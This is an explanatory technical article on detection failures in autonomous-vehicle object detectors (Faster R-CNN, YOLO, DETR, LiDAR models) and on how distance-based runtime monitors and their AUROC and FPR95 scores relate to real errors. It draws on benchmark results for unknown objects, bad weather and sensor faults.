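# Detection failures in autonomous vehicles and Mahalanobis-distance monitoring of deep-network object detectors

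## What does an object detector do in a car, and what counts as a failure?

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use object detectors to find vehicles, people and obstacles. An object detector is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings are learned from labelled examples. It takes a camera image, or a scan from a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), and outputs boxes around the objects. Each box comes with a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors handle most ordinary scenes well, but they make mistakes. If the network outputs no box for a person standing in the road, the rest of the car's software receives a list of objects with no sign that one is missing.

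Engineers have responded with monitors, which run alongside the detector and flag outputs or whole frames that shouldn't be trusted. Many monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is compared with the training data, most often using the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the distance from the average training example, scaled by the data's spread. This helps only if the unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the detector gets wrong, which is far from obvious. Judging whether they are requires knowing what the detector computes before it produces its output and what researchers count as "wrong".

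### One frame, from pixels to planning

Our example is a single frame from a forward camera, run through Faster R-CNN, the detector that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). The detector is old, but its parts are easy to separate, and researchers still build monitors for it.

The frame first enters the backbone, a network that slides small filters across the image, layer after layer. It outputs a feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a feature vector, a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. A frame of 1000 by 600 pixels becomes a grid of about 60 by 40. Early layers keep fine detail, while later layers carry more information about what kind of thing is in the patch.

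Next, a small network scans the grid for regions that might contain an object. At each position it evaluates nine reference boxes (three sizes, each in three shapes), which yields roughly 20,000 candidates per frame. The network adjusts each candidate's position and size and gives it an "objectness" score. Ren and colleagues define objectness as membership in the set of known classes, as opposed to background. A mattress on the road therefore counts as background during training if the class list doesn't include mattresses.

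Most of the candidates overlap heavily. Detectors usually handle this with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the boxes that remain. The measure of overlap is IoU (intersection over union), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. With an IoU limit of 0.7, about 2,000 boxes remain, and Ren and colleagues got good accuracy while passing only the best 300 to the final stage.

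The detector then cuts each region out of the feature map and shrinks it to a fixed size, typically a 7 by 7 grid. The last layers turn this grid into a score for every class and a refined box. The detector drops boxes that score below a threshold and removes the remaining duplicates with another round of suppression.

The boxes then go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame, and the tracked objects go to a planner, which chooses a path. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives typical rates for a drone of about 30 frames a second for detection and tracking, and about 10 plans a second. In a stack like this, the planner receives the list of objects but not the image. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) points out that when an object is missed, the planner gets no explicit indication that anything is missing.

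### Other detectors, other places to attach a monitor

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which proposes regions and then classifies them. Single-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO, a single-stage detector that divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, together with class probabilities for each cell. Its confidence score is meant to equal the probability that the box holds an object times the box's IoU with that object, so a score can be low because an object is unlikely to be there or because the box is expected to fit poorly. YOLO was fast (45 frames a second in 2015) but weak on small objects in groups, because each cell could hold only one class.

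Some designs also omit duplicate removal. DETR, which uses the transformer architecture also used in language models, fills each of a fixed set of slots with one object or the label "no object". *YOLO26* (2026) lists two recent YOLO versions that omit the suppression step, YOLOv10 from 2024 and YOLO26 itself.

LiDAR detectors start from a cloud of points. PointPillars sorts the points into vertical columns and arranges the columns into a top-down image that an ordinary image network can process. CenterPoint builds on this and computes a heat map whose peaks mark the centres of objects. The detectors output three-dimensional boxes, each described by seven numbers that give its position, size and heading.

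These differences determine which features a monitor can use. A two-stage detector has a separate feature vector for every region it classifies, so a monitor can assess boxes individually, but only for regions that passed the proposal stage. A YOLO-type detector has grids of features instead. The YOLOv8 model used in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) has three, ranging from 80 by 80 for small objects to 20 by 20 for large ones. Other monitors use features from the backbone rather than from individual regions. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) averages the features in each backbone layer over the whole image, for both Faster R-CNN and DETR. This takes little computation and works across detector designs, but it produces a single result for the frame and doesn't show where in the image the problem is.

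### What counts as a failure

A detector can go wrong in four ways:

- It misses an object: a real object has no sufficiently overlapping box.
- It raises a false alarm: a box has no real object under it.
- It puts the wrong class on a box.
- It places a box badly, so that the box covers too little of the object or too much around it.

Types of detection failure overlap in practice because researchers score a detector by matching its boxes to boxes that human annotators drew. A match usually requires the same class and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. If the detector labels a cyclist "pedestrian", the error counts as both a missed cyclist and a false detection of a pedestrian.

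Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector outputs a box of the same size, shifted slightly to one side. Both thresholds are 0.5, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments.

| Sideways error | Shared area | Combined area | IoU | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 | found |
| 15 pixels | 2,500 | 5,500 | 0.45 | 0.80 | missed |
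| 10 pixels | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.45 | missed |

The first and second rows differ by five pixels. In the second row, the planner still receives a confident box that covers more than half of the pedestrian, which is very different from receiving no box. A car 200 pixels wide with the same 15-pixel error would have an IoU of 0.86 and pass easily. Redmon and colleagues also noted that a small error reduces the IoU of a small box much more than that of a large one. This affects pedestrians, especially distant ones, because their boxes are small.

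The result in the third row depends on the score threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues keep every LiDAR detection with a score above 0.1, so the third pedestrian counts as found. They also match boxes to objects by distance instead of overlap, following the rules of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. An object counts as missed if no box of its class is centred within 3 metres of it. This is generous for a pedestrian, since a box 2.5 metres away still counts as a detection. They acknowledge that their label can't be used to distinguish an object with no box at all from one with a badly placed box either.

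Failures can also be defined by frame instead of by object. Zimmermann and colleagues call a frame unsafe if the detector misses even one person in it, but concede that this rule may be too coarse for some uses. It treats missing one person at the back of a crowd the same as missing the only person on a crossing. Yatbaz and colleagues count only objects up to 50 metres ahead of the car and within 5.5 metres to either side.

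Annotators make mistakes too. Some apparent false alarms from Keser and Knoll's monitor occurred in frames where the detector had correctly boxed distant vehicles, or a bicycle, that nobody had labelled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the original labels of several standard datasets with a re-checked set, and many more objects are missing from the original labels. A monitor's measured error therefore includes some labelling error, so small differences between monitors may not be meaningful.

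### New objects and changed conditions

Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the network's training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The term OOD covers at least two quite different situations.

A detector can encounter a new kind of object, or a familiar object in changed conditions such as fog, snow, night or a faulty sensor. As an example of a new object, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose class list, from the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, includes no dogs. The network therefore cannot label the dog correctly. A familiar object is on the class list, so the detector may well label it correctly even in changed conditions. Cleaning up the image or switching to a backup sensor might help with fog, but neither would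 enable the network to identify the dog.

Some cases fall in between, where the object belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples. An overturned truck is one such case, and a pedestrian in a winter coat is another if all the training images were taken in summer. Ferreira and colleagues treat these as a separate type of shift because removing noise from the image would not make the object look like the training examples.

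Ferreira and colleagues also object to testing monitors only on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They would rather score a monitor on whether it catches wrong predictions, because many OOD inputs are harmless and detectors often make errors on in-distribution (ID) inputs. For example, a light drizzle may be new to the network without affecting the boxes it predicts. A detector can also easily miss a half-hidden child on a sunny street, even though the scene is familiar.

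### What a monitor can look at

A monitor could check the raw input before the detector processes it. One common method trains a second network to compress and rebuild training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unusual. But such a monitor is independent of the detector, so it has no information about which inputs the detector handles badly.

Monitors that read the detector's internal features address that. Some use the Mahalanobis distance. Others use introspection, which means predicting the detector's errors from those same features, usually with a small extra network. Introspection requires examples of the detector's past successes and failures for training, whereas the Mahalanobis distance requires only examples of normal data.

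A detector's confidence scores are the easiest signs of failure to check, since the detector already outputs them. But when it misses an object, it may produce no box for that object, and therefore no score to check.

The remaining source of evidence is agreement between frames or sensors. A detection that appears and disappears over successive frames is suspicious, because real cars don't do that. In their survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) describe a system that projects each box from one camera of a stereo pair into the other camera's image. If the second image has no box in the matching place, the detector may have missed something there. LiDAR can also be used to check a camera's detections. Extra sensors cost money, though, and this kind of check works much better for an object's location than for its class.

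An alarm is only useful if the car can respond to it. The usual responses are to hand control to the driver or to brake, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing over is dangerous when the driver has little time to react, and braking is dangerous on a motorway. False alarms are therefore a safety risk as well as an annoyance.

### How researchers score detectors and monitors

The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes, which in descending order of confidence are correct, correct, false, correct, false. Precision is calculated down the list each time the detector finds a new pedestrian, giving 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which contributes zero. The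 average precision for pedestrians is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If the same detector scores 0.91 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80.

Mean average precision (mAP) can hide large differences between classes. One version of Faster R-CNN scored 73.2% on the general photo benchmark PASCAL VOC 2007, with 86.4% for cats, 76.7% for people and 38.8% for potted plants. Keser and Knoll avoid mAP when they label frames for their monitor because it can also mask individual missed objects.

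The most common score for monitors is AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a random bad case a higher suspicion score than a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Suppose a monitor assigns suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to four unfamiliar frames and 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to five familiar ones. Of the 20 possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar frame, the unfamiliar frame has the higher score in 16, so the AUROC is 0.80.

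The same scores give a different AUROC if "bad" means that the detector missed someone. The 0.9 frame now counts as good, because the detector found everyone in it despite the fog. The 0.1 frame counts as bad, because it shows an ordinary street where the detector missed a cyclist. If the other seven frames keep their labels, the bad frame gets the higher score in only 8 of the 20 pairs of one bad and one good frame. The AUROC falls to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A high AUROC for spotting unfamiliar inputs therefore does not guarantee a high AUROC for spotting errors, or vice versa.

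AUROC averages over all possible alarm thresholds, but a monitor in a car has to use one. FPR95 is the share of OOD cases that the monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID cases, so lower is better. If the monitor accepts 12 out of 40 frames with unknown objects, the FPR95 is 30%.

"False positive rate" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In FPR95, the "positive" case is the familiar one, so a false positive is an OOD case that the monitor accepts. Ferreira and colleagues instead use the term for the share of valid inputs that the monitor rejects, and Zimmermann and colleagues also mean false alarms when they fix their false positive rate at 5%. The best version of the TRIM monitor has an AUROC of 0.704, and when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, its false-alarm rate is 0.759. It therefore raises the alarm on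 about 3,900 of the 5,101 good frames in the test set, and fewer than one alarm in five is real. A reader who took 0.759 for an FPR95 would wrongly conclude that the monitor misses about three quarters of the dangerous cases.

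## Why do detectors fail on unusual inputs?

A monitor that reads a detector's features can catch a failure only if those features differ from normal. Whether they differ depends largely on the cause of the failure.

### A fixed list of classes

The last layer of a detector computes a score for each class on its list, and often one more for background. In many designs, the softmax function then turns the scores into confidences by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The confidences always add up to 1, even when none of the options fits. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, blame this design for the confident labels that image classifiers give to pictures people find meaningless.

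Suppose a classifier has three classes and its feature vectors contain two numbers. The car score is the first number, the pedestrian score is the second, and the cyclist score is the negative of their sum. The detector outputs a box if the highest confidence is at least 0.5.

| Input | Feature vector | Scores (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Confidence in "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car | (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 0.88 |
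| Unknown object A | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 | 0.43 |
| Unknown object B | (9, 3) | 9, 3, −12 | 0.998 |

Object B is far from the typical car, yet the network gives it a higher confidence score than the typical car. Tripling the vector triples the gaps between the scores, and softmax depends only on those gaps. No step in the calculation measures distance to the training examples. Object A falls below the threshold and gets no box, so the same design can produce both a false label and a missed object.

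In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a three-class softmax classifier on artificial two-dimensional data and found the same overconfidence far from the training points. They also show a Faster R-CNN, trained on the driving dataset BDD100K, confidently labelling a moose as one of its known classes. A confidence threshold doesn't fix this. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out that softmax cannot return "none of the known classes", and that a network's behaviour far from its training data is poorly defined.

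A background class gives the network a label for objects outside the known classes, but the network learns that class from whatever surrounds the labelled objects, such as grass, trees and sky. No dataset can include samples of everything else in the world.

### The first open-set test

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) make that last argument in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, the first formal study of how detectors respond to objects outside their class list. They trained detectors on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and tested them on both known and unknown objects. Their opening example shows elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which belongs to those classes. Faster R-CNN's output includes "cow" with 0.96 confidence and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, outputs "cow" with 0.77.

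RetinaNet often gives unknown objects a high class score, even though it scores each class separately instead of using softmax and so could in principle score every class low. Dhamija and colleagues found that the objectness score in YOLO detectors, which is supposed to be high only for known classes, was also high for many unknown objects.

A score called Wilderness Impact measures how much unknown objects reduce a detector's precision. It is the precision on ordinary test images divided by the precision after images of unknown objects are added, minus 1. If a detector outputs 1,000 boxes on the ordinary images, 800 of them correct, and another 100 on the unknown objects, all of them wrong, its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.73 and the Wilderness Impact is 0.10.

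Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, later ran a Faster R-CNN on one of these test splits, which adds 4,952 images with no PASCAL VOC class to the normal test set. They report a Wilderness Impact of 1.63, apparently as a percentage, or about 16 extra wrong boxes for every 1,000 ordinary ones. That rate is low, but they also note that a detector would get a perfect score by treating every unknown object as background. A car's detector could therefore ignore a moose and still score perfectly.

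### Objects that nobody labelled

Training images contain many objects that aren't on the class list, like the mattress in the earlier example. These objects are unlabelled, so they count as background. If traffic cones appear without a label in a thousand training images, the network is penalised each time it puts a box on one. It learns to output nothing for cones, which may be worse than never having seen one.

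Unlabelled objects are common even in data made for testing how detectors handle unknown objects. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes a relabelled version of one such dataset with over four times as many unknown-object annotations as the original. The first annotators had missed objects such as traffic cones.

The suppression isn't complete, though. Fontanel and colleagues measured how strongly the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN responds to objects on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.98 for known objects and 0.97 for unknown ones. A standard Faster R-CNN can therefore find an unknown object at the proposal stage and still discard it at the final classifier. However, the backbone had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, so some of the "unknown" objects may not have been new to it.

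They tried to use this leftover response by marking high-scoring, unlabelled regions of the training images as "unknown" and training the classifier on them. The best version found about 5% of the unknown objects in the test set, and fewer than 3% of its "unknown" boxes were correct. Evidently, a high proposal score doesn't separate real objects from clutter very well.

Researchers sometimes deliberately train detectors to ignore certain objects. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop a driving detector from labelling horses as pedestrians, since a false pedestrian could trigger emergency braking. They retrained it with about 100 horse images marked as background, and the number of "pedestrian" boxes on the remaining horse images fell from over 1,000 to about 300. However, if a horse is standing in the road, a box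 with the wrong label is probably safer than no box.

### Fog, darkness and new cameras

A detector can fail on objects it was trained to detect if conditions differ from those in its training images. The filters in its early layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, such as the edge between a dark car and a pale road. Fog reduces those differences, glare removes some of them, and darkness makes them hard to distinguish from sensor noise. A new camera can change colours, sharpness and apparent object sizes. The later layers still process the altered signals with weights learned from the training images.

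In the three-class example, suppose fog moves the typical car's feature vector from (3, 1) to (1, 1). The scores become 1, 1 and −2, and the confidence in "car" falls from 0.88 to 0.49. This is just below the threshold, so the detector outputs no box for the car. Real networks have many more layers, and some of them rescale their inputs, which can cancel part of the change.

A shift doesn't always lower the detector's confidence, because it can move the features towards the wrong class. Dhamija and colleagues show a detector labelling known objects in unusual conditions, such as snow or rain, as "bottle" with confidences of 0.76 and 0.95. Another scene yields "train" at 0.86 for a region that contains only background.

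### Too little evidence

Distant objects are hard to detect in any weather. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a 1.7-metre pedestrian as 85 pixels tall at 20 metres and 17 pixels tall at 100 metres. After the backbone reduces the image to a grid of about 60 by 40, the distant pedestrian is roughly one cell tall and a third of a cell wide, so most of that cell covers road or wall.

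LiDAR has a similar problem, because its beams spread out. If a sensor's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a pedestrian half a metre wide returns about 345 points at 10 metres but only about 14 at 50 metres. If a parked car hides the lower half of the body, about 7 are left, and a signpost could produce much the same pattern.

Results from He and colleagues suggest how large the effect is for cameras. Their YOLOv10 model, trained on BDD100K, had an mAP of 0.263 overall, 0.028 for objects smaller in area than a 32-by-32-pixel square, and 0.066 for objects more than half covered by another object's box. IoU is stricter with small boxes, which explains part of the gap for small objects.

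Faster R-CNN normally ignores its background score when it outputs boxes. The same team changed it to drop any box whose background score was higher than its score for any object class. On BDD100K, precision rose from 0.61 to 0.76, but recall fell from 0.72 to 0.64 because the detector also dropped some real objects. Most of the dropped boxes were badly placed, and many were on small or half-hidden objects, near the edge of the image or in difficult light.

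### Do current detectors still behave this way?

Detectors have improved a lot since 2020, but they still put boxes on things they have no class for. He et al. collected two sets of 1,000 images containing none of the detectors' classes, so every box is an error. One set shows objects similar to the known classes, and the other shows dissimilar objects or plain backgrounds. The table gives the number of boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25, including those from RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector designed for real-time use.

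| Detector | Training data | Boxes on similar objects | Boxes on dissimilar objects or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | PASCAL VOC | 946 | 440 |
| YOLOv10 | BDD100K | 701 | 666 |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 2,150 | 1,335 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 2,576 | 1,634 |
| RT-DETR | PASCAL VOC | 2,311 | 1,589 |
| RT-DETR | BDD100K | 3,145 | 1,220 |

The newer architecture doesn't solve the problem. However, the counts aren't a fair way to rank the detectors, because a confidence of 0.25 can mean different things in different designs. It is also a low threshold. The BDD100K version of YOLOv10 had an average confidence of 0.46 on the similar objects, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove many of these boxes, along with some correct ones.

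He and colleagues' general explanation is that training fixes the boundary between object and background only where there is training data. Elsewhere nothing stops the network from being confident. They also sort the errors that remained after their retraining and filtering into three kinds:

- Some objects look very like a known class. The detector labelled a white tiger cub "cat" and a narrow bench "chair".
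- Sometimes the surroundings seem to produce the label. A monkey on grass became a "bird", and an offshore drilling platform became a "boat".
- A rough outline can be enough. A plant shaped like a bird became a "bird", and a sculpture of a bear in clothes became a "person".

Some of the evidence that surroundings affect detections comes from maps of where the network's activations are strongest. In many false "bird" detections, the strong activations were on vegetation. He and colleagues suggest that the network learned to predict "bird" from either a bird's features or its usual background alone. That is plausible, but strong activations on vegetation don't prove that the vegetation caused the label. Replacing the background and running the detector again would be a more direct test.

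Detectors can also miss unknown objects entirely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR and found that they tended to mistake unknown objects for known ones when the two were similar and to ignore dissimilar ones. On one widely used set of test photos, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K output no boxes for 59% of the images. Many of these are general photos rather than road scenes, and a driving detector has no reason to detect cutlery. But missing an object in the car's lane would be a serious failure. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes the same two outcomes for detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras. It proposes replacing the class list with two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", based on whether the object is in the car's path.

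Another way to avoid a fixed list of classes is to use an open-vocabulary detector, which learns from images paired with text and looks for whatever class names the user types in. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two such detectors, Grounding DINO-L and LLMDet-L, on 5,000 everyday photos from the COCO dataset, requesting only 8 of its 80 classes at a time. Grounding DINO-L put a requested label on 52% of the objects from unrequested classes, and LLMDet-L on 58%. In one photo, a detector labeled a vase "bowl" because "vase" wasn't on the list. These percentages include any box scoring above 0.05, and the vase scored only 0.294, so a stricter threshold would remove many such errors.

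These detectors fail partly for a new reason, which is that they mix the text into the image features, so removing a name changes how the network represents the object. When Zhang and colleagues removed an object's own name inside Grounding DINO-L, the chance of a false label rose by about 16 percentage points more than when they removed the name of something absent. Adding likely names for the scene, without allowing them as answers, cut the false labels to about 11 and 25 per 100 objects. This works only if something can suggest a suitable name, which is hardest for the most unusual objects.

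Adding an "unknown" label doesn't fully solve the problem either. The open-set detector in *Beyond Proposals* (2026) compares the evidence within each region to settle conflicts between known and unknown labels. If that evidence wrongly favours a known class, the detector can suppress the correct "unknown" label.

### Which failures leave a trace?

Object B in the three-class example would be easy for a distance-based monitor to catch. Its confidence is almost perfect, but its feature vector is far from every training example, which is the case these monitors are designed to detect.

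The network represents an unknown object whose features land at (3, 1) exactly as it represents a car, so those features can't reveal that the object is unknown. Something close to this seems to happen in practice. The tiger cub, the monkey and the bear sculpture got past a filter that measures how far a box's features are from the nearest training examples. He et al. chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

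A monitor that checks only the final boxes will miss a suppressed object such as a traffic cone, even if the proposal stage responds strongly to it. A monitor that learns what is normal from whole training images will also miss the cone. Those images contained many unlabelled cones, which trained the detector to ignore cones and also make a cone's features look normal to the monitor.

Fog or a new camera changes features across most of the image, so the shift should be easy to measure. However, the size of the shift doesn't reliably predict whether the detector will fail. Light drizzle can cause a large shift without affecting detection, and a small shift may be enough to lower the detector's confidence in a pedestrian to just below the detection threshold.

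Small and half-hidden objects probably produce the weakest signal. A pedestrian who fills one cell of a 60-by-40 grid contributes 1/2,400 of the frame's average, so even a large change in that cell barely moves the average. Checking cells individually avoids this problem, but the training images also contain many distant, blurry pedestrians and many patches of empty road, so a cell that could be either closely resembles the training data.

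## How often do detectors miss or mislabel objects in driving datasets?

Error rates vary widely with what the test images contain. In the studies below, one Faster R-CNN misses about 5% of adult pedestrians, and another misses about 80% of a set of unusual objects in or near the car's path. Almost all such figures come from a few public datasets or from later tests that reuse their images.

### The datasets

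- KITTI (2012) comes from a mid-sized German city and combines cameras with LiDAR. Its standard test covers only cars, pedestrians and cyclists in front of the vehicle, in daylight and good weather.
- Cityscapes contains camera images from 50 cities, mostly German, also in daylight and clear weather. It has boxes for eight kinds of road user and vehicle, but none for animals or debris.
- BDD100K consists of 100,000 dashcam videos from the United States, with boxes for ten classes on one frame per video. It includes rain, snow and night, but has no LiDAR.
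- nuScenes has 1,000 clips of about 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore. Six cameras and a LiDAR cover all directions, and the standard test has ten classes. It includes rain and night, but not snow.
- Waymo Open combines cameras and LiDAR in several American cities. It puts all vehicles in a single class, so it can't show whether a detector confuses a car with a truck.

Unusual hazards are rare in all five, because most of the recordings show ordinary traffic on well-kept city streets.

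### Rare objects

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 real driving scenes with 5,937 unusual road hazards. The scenes come from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. Each hazard blocks the car's path, or is about to, and is either outside the common classes or an odd example of one. More than 90% are outside the common classes. These include dogs and strollers, but most are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment.

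The team searched ONCE by grouping LiDAR points above the ground into objects, then removing buildings, plants and other background, along with anything an existing detector had already boxed as a common object. They checked the remaining candidates by hand. The dataset is probably harder than a random sample of hazards because it leaves out many of the objects a detector would find.

The main score is recall averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely fitting boxes lower it. The table shows RetinaNet's results in percent. SODA10M is another Chinese driving dataset, with six labelled classes.

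| Training data | Dataset's own test images | CODA, common classes | CODA, all objects | CODA, all objects, IoU limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | 50.7 | 28.7 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| BDD100K | 40.4 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Waymo | 47.7 | 24.5 | 8.4 | 15.6 |

The best overall score in the study is 12.8%. Even at the most lenient IoU threshold, the best detector found only a quarter of the objects. The "all objects" columns ignore the class label, so a cone labelled "pedestrian" counts as found.

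Li and colleagues also scored the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN alone. When trained on BDD100K, it found 20.0% of the objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 19.2% for the complete detector. This result is surprising because Fontanel and colleagues had found that the proposal stage responds almost as strongly to unknown objects as to known ones. However, they tested it on everyday photos, and a strong response doesn't guarantee a well-placed box. In driving scenes, the final classifier doesn't seem to be the main reason detectors miss these objects.

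More recent detectors still have this problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained DINO-DETR, a successor to DETR, on NuImages, a camera-only companion to nuScenes. They tested it on three collections of unknown objects and counted any box on an object as a success, whatever its label.

They then trained a second version on street scenes with added hazards. An image generator painted unusual objects into the scenes, an open-vocabulary detector checked that the objects had appeared, and the second version learned to label them "unknown".

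| Test set | Unknown objects | Found by ordinary version | Its false alarms | Found after extra training | False alarms after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% | 144 | 85.2% | 471 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% | 3,932 | 64.6% | 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% | 6,772 | 57.3% | 1,222 |

The ordinary version found just over a quarter of the objects in the two sets of road obstacles, close to the best CODA result at an IoU limit of 0.5. Because the datasets differ, this comparison doesn't measure progress since 2022, but it gives no sign that better detectors alone have solved the problem. The ordinary version's false alarms may be overstated, because the scoring treats every box as an "unknown" prediction and so may penalise correct boxes on ordinary cars.

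Training on images with painted-in hazards clearly helps with isolated obstacles, though mAP on known classes fell slightly, from 42.2 to 40.6. It didn't help the detector find more objects in RoadAnomaly, a set of web images with unfamiliar viewpoints. Some of those images show whole flocks of sheep, while the training images had at most three unusual objects each. On LostAndFound, two out of three "unknown" boxes were still wrong.

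### Bad weather and faulty sensors

Dense fog and heavy snow are hard to film on demand, so most researchers simulate them. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied 15 distortions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, to test images at five strengths each. The detectors had not seen any of these distortions in training. The team also tested the detectors on a more realistic fog simulation and on real images from BDD100K. The table shows average precision for Faster R-CNN, averaged over the same ten IoU thresholds.

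| Training images | Test images | Normal conditions | Changed conditions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 15 simulated distortions | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Cityscapes | Light simulated fog | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83% |
| Cityscapes | Dense simulated fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% |
| BDD100K, clear weather | Real rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% |
| BDD100K, clear weather | Real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% |
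| BDD100K, daytime | Real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |

In the fog simulation, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β describes the density of the fog. At 50 metres, an object keeps 78% of its contrast in the light fog (β = 0.005 per metre) and 37% in the dense fog (β = 0.02 per metre).

The real conditions reduced accuracy much less than the simulated distortions did, partly because many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. The five levels of artificial noise are also a stress test rather than a sample of the weather a car will meet, so the 33% is not an estimate of accuracy in bad weather.

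On PASCAL VOC images, Michaelis and colleagues found a weak tendency for the detector to keep more of its accuracy under distortions that changed the pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and added brightness alter nearly every pixel but leave most edges in place, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels but ruins the local detail that the network's early filters rely on. A monitor that measured only the change in pixels would therefore tend to give its strongest warnings for the less harmful distortions. Distances between feature vectors may track harm better, since features reflect what the network responds to, but this has to be shown separately.

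Stronger detectors also lose accuracy on distorted images. On distorted COCO photos, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 36.3 to 18.2 and the best detector in the study fell from 50.6 to 32.7, a loss of about 18 points each. If that pattern still holds, current detectors should score higher on distorted images than those of 2019 but still lose a good deal compared with normal images. Adding copies of the training images, repainted in the style of random artworks, raised the Cityscapes score under distortion from 12.2 to 17.2 and barely changed the score on normal images.

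Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of test to three-dimensional detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, using 27 simulated corruptions at five strengths. The next table gives mAP on nuScenes for three detectors. BEVFormer uses only cameras, CenterPoint uses only LiDAR, and BEVFusion uses both.

| Condition | BEVFormer | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
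|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Faulty motion correction | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |
| LiDAR view partly lost | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |

The LiDAR detector, CenterPoint, scored worst when there were small errors in the estimate of the car's movement. A LiDAR takes a fraction of a second to sweep its surroundings, and the car moves in the meantime, so software uses this estimate to correct the points. The errors cut CenterPoint's score by four-fifths. The objects and weather in these tests were ordinary, so a monitor would have to detect a fault inside the car.

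Using two kinds of sensor helps most when only one of them fails. On KITTI, simulated snow affected both, and the score of Focals Conv, a detector that combines them, fell from 85.9 to 34.8. The score of PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, fell from 84.4 to 52.4.

The effect of rain on a detector can also depend heavily on its training data. Simulated rain reduced PointPillars' score on KITTI from 78.4 to 36.2, but its score on nuScenes stayed at 27.7. Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes detectors are less affected because their training data already include bad weather. The comparison is imperfect because the nuScenes version starts from a much lower score and the two datasets match boxes to objects differently.

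*MultiCorrupt* (2024), a later benchmark for detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras, also adds artificial corruptions to nuScenes. It does so because, according to the paper, real bad-weather datasets cover few situations and differ from the training data in many ways besides weather.

### A different place or camera

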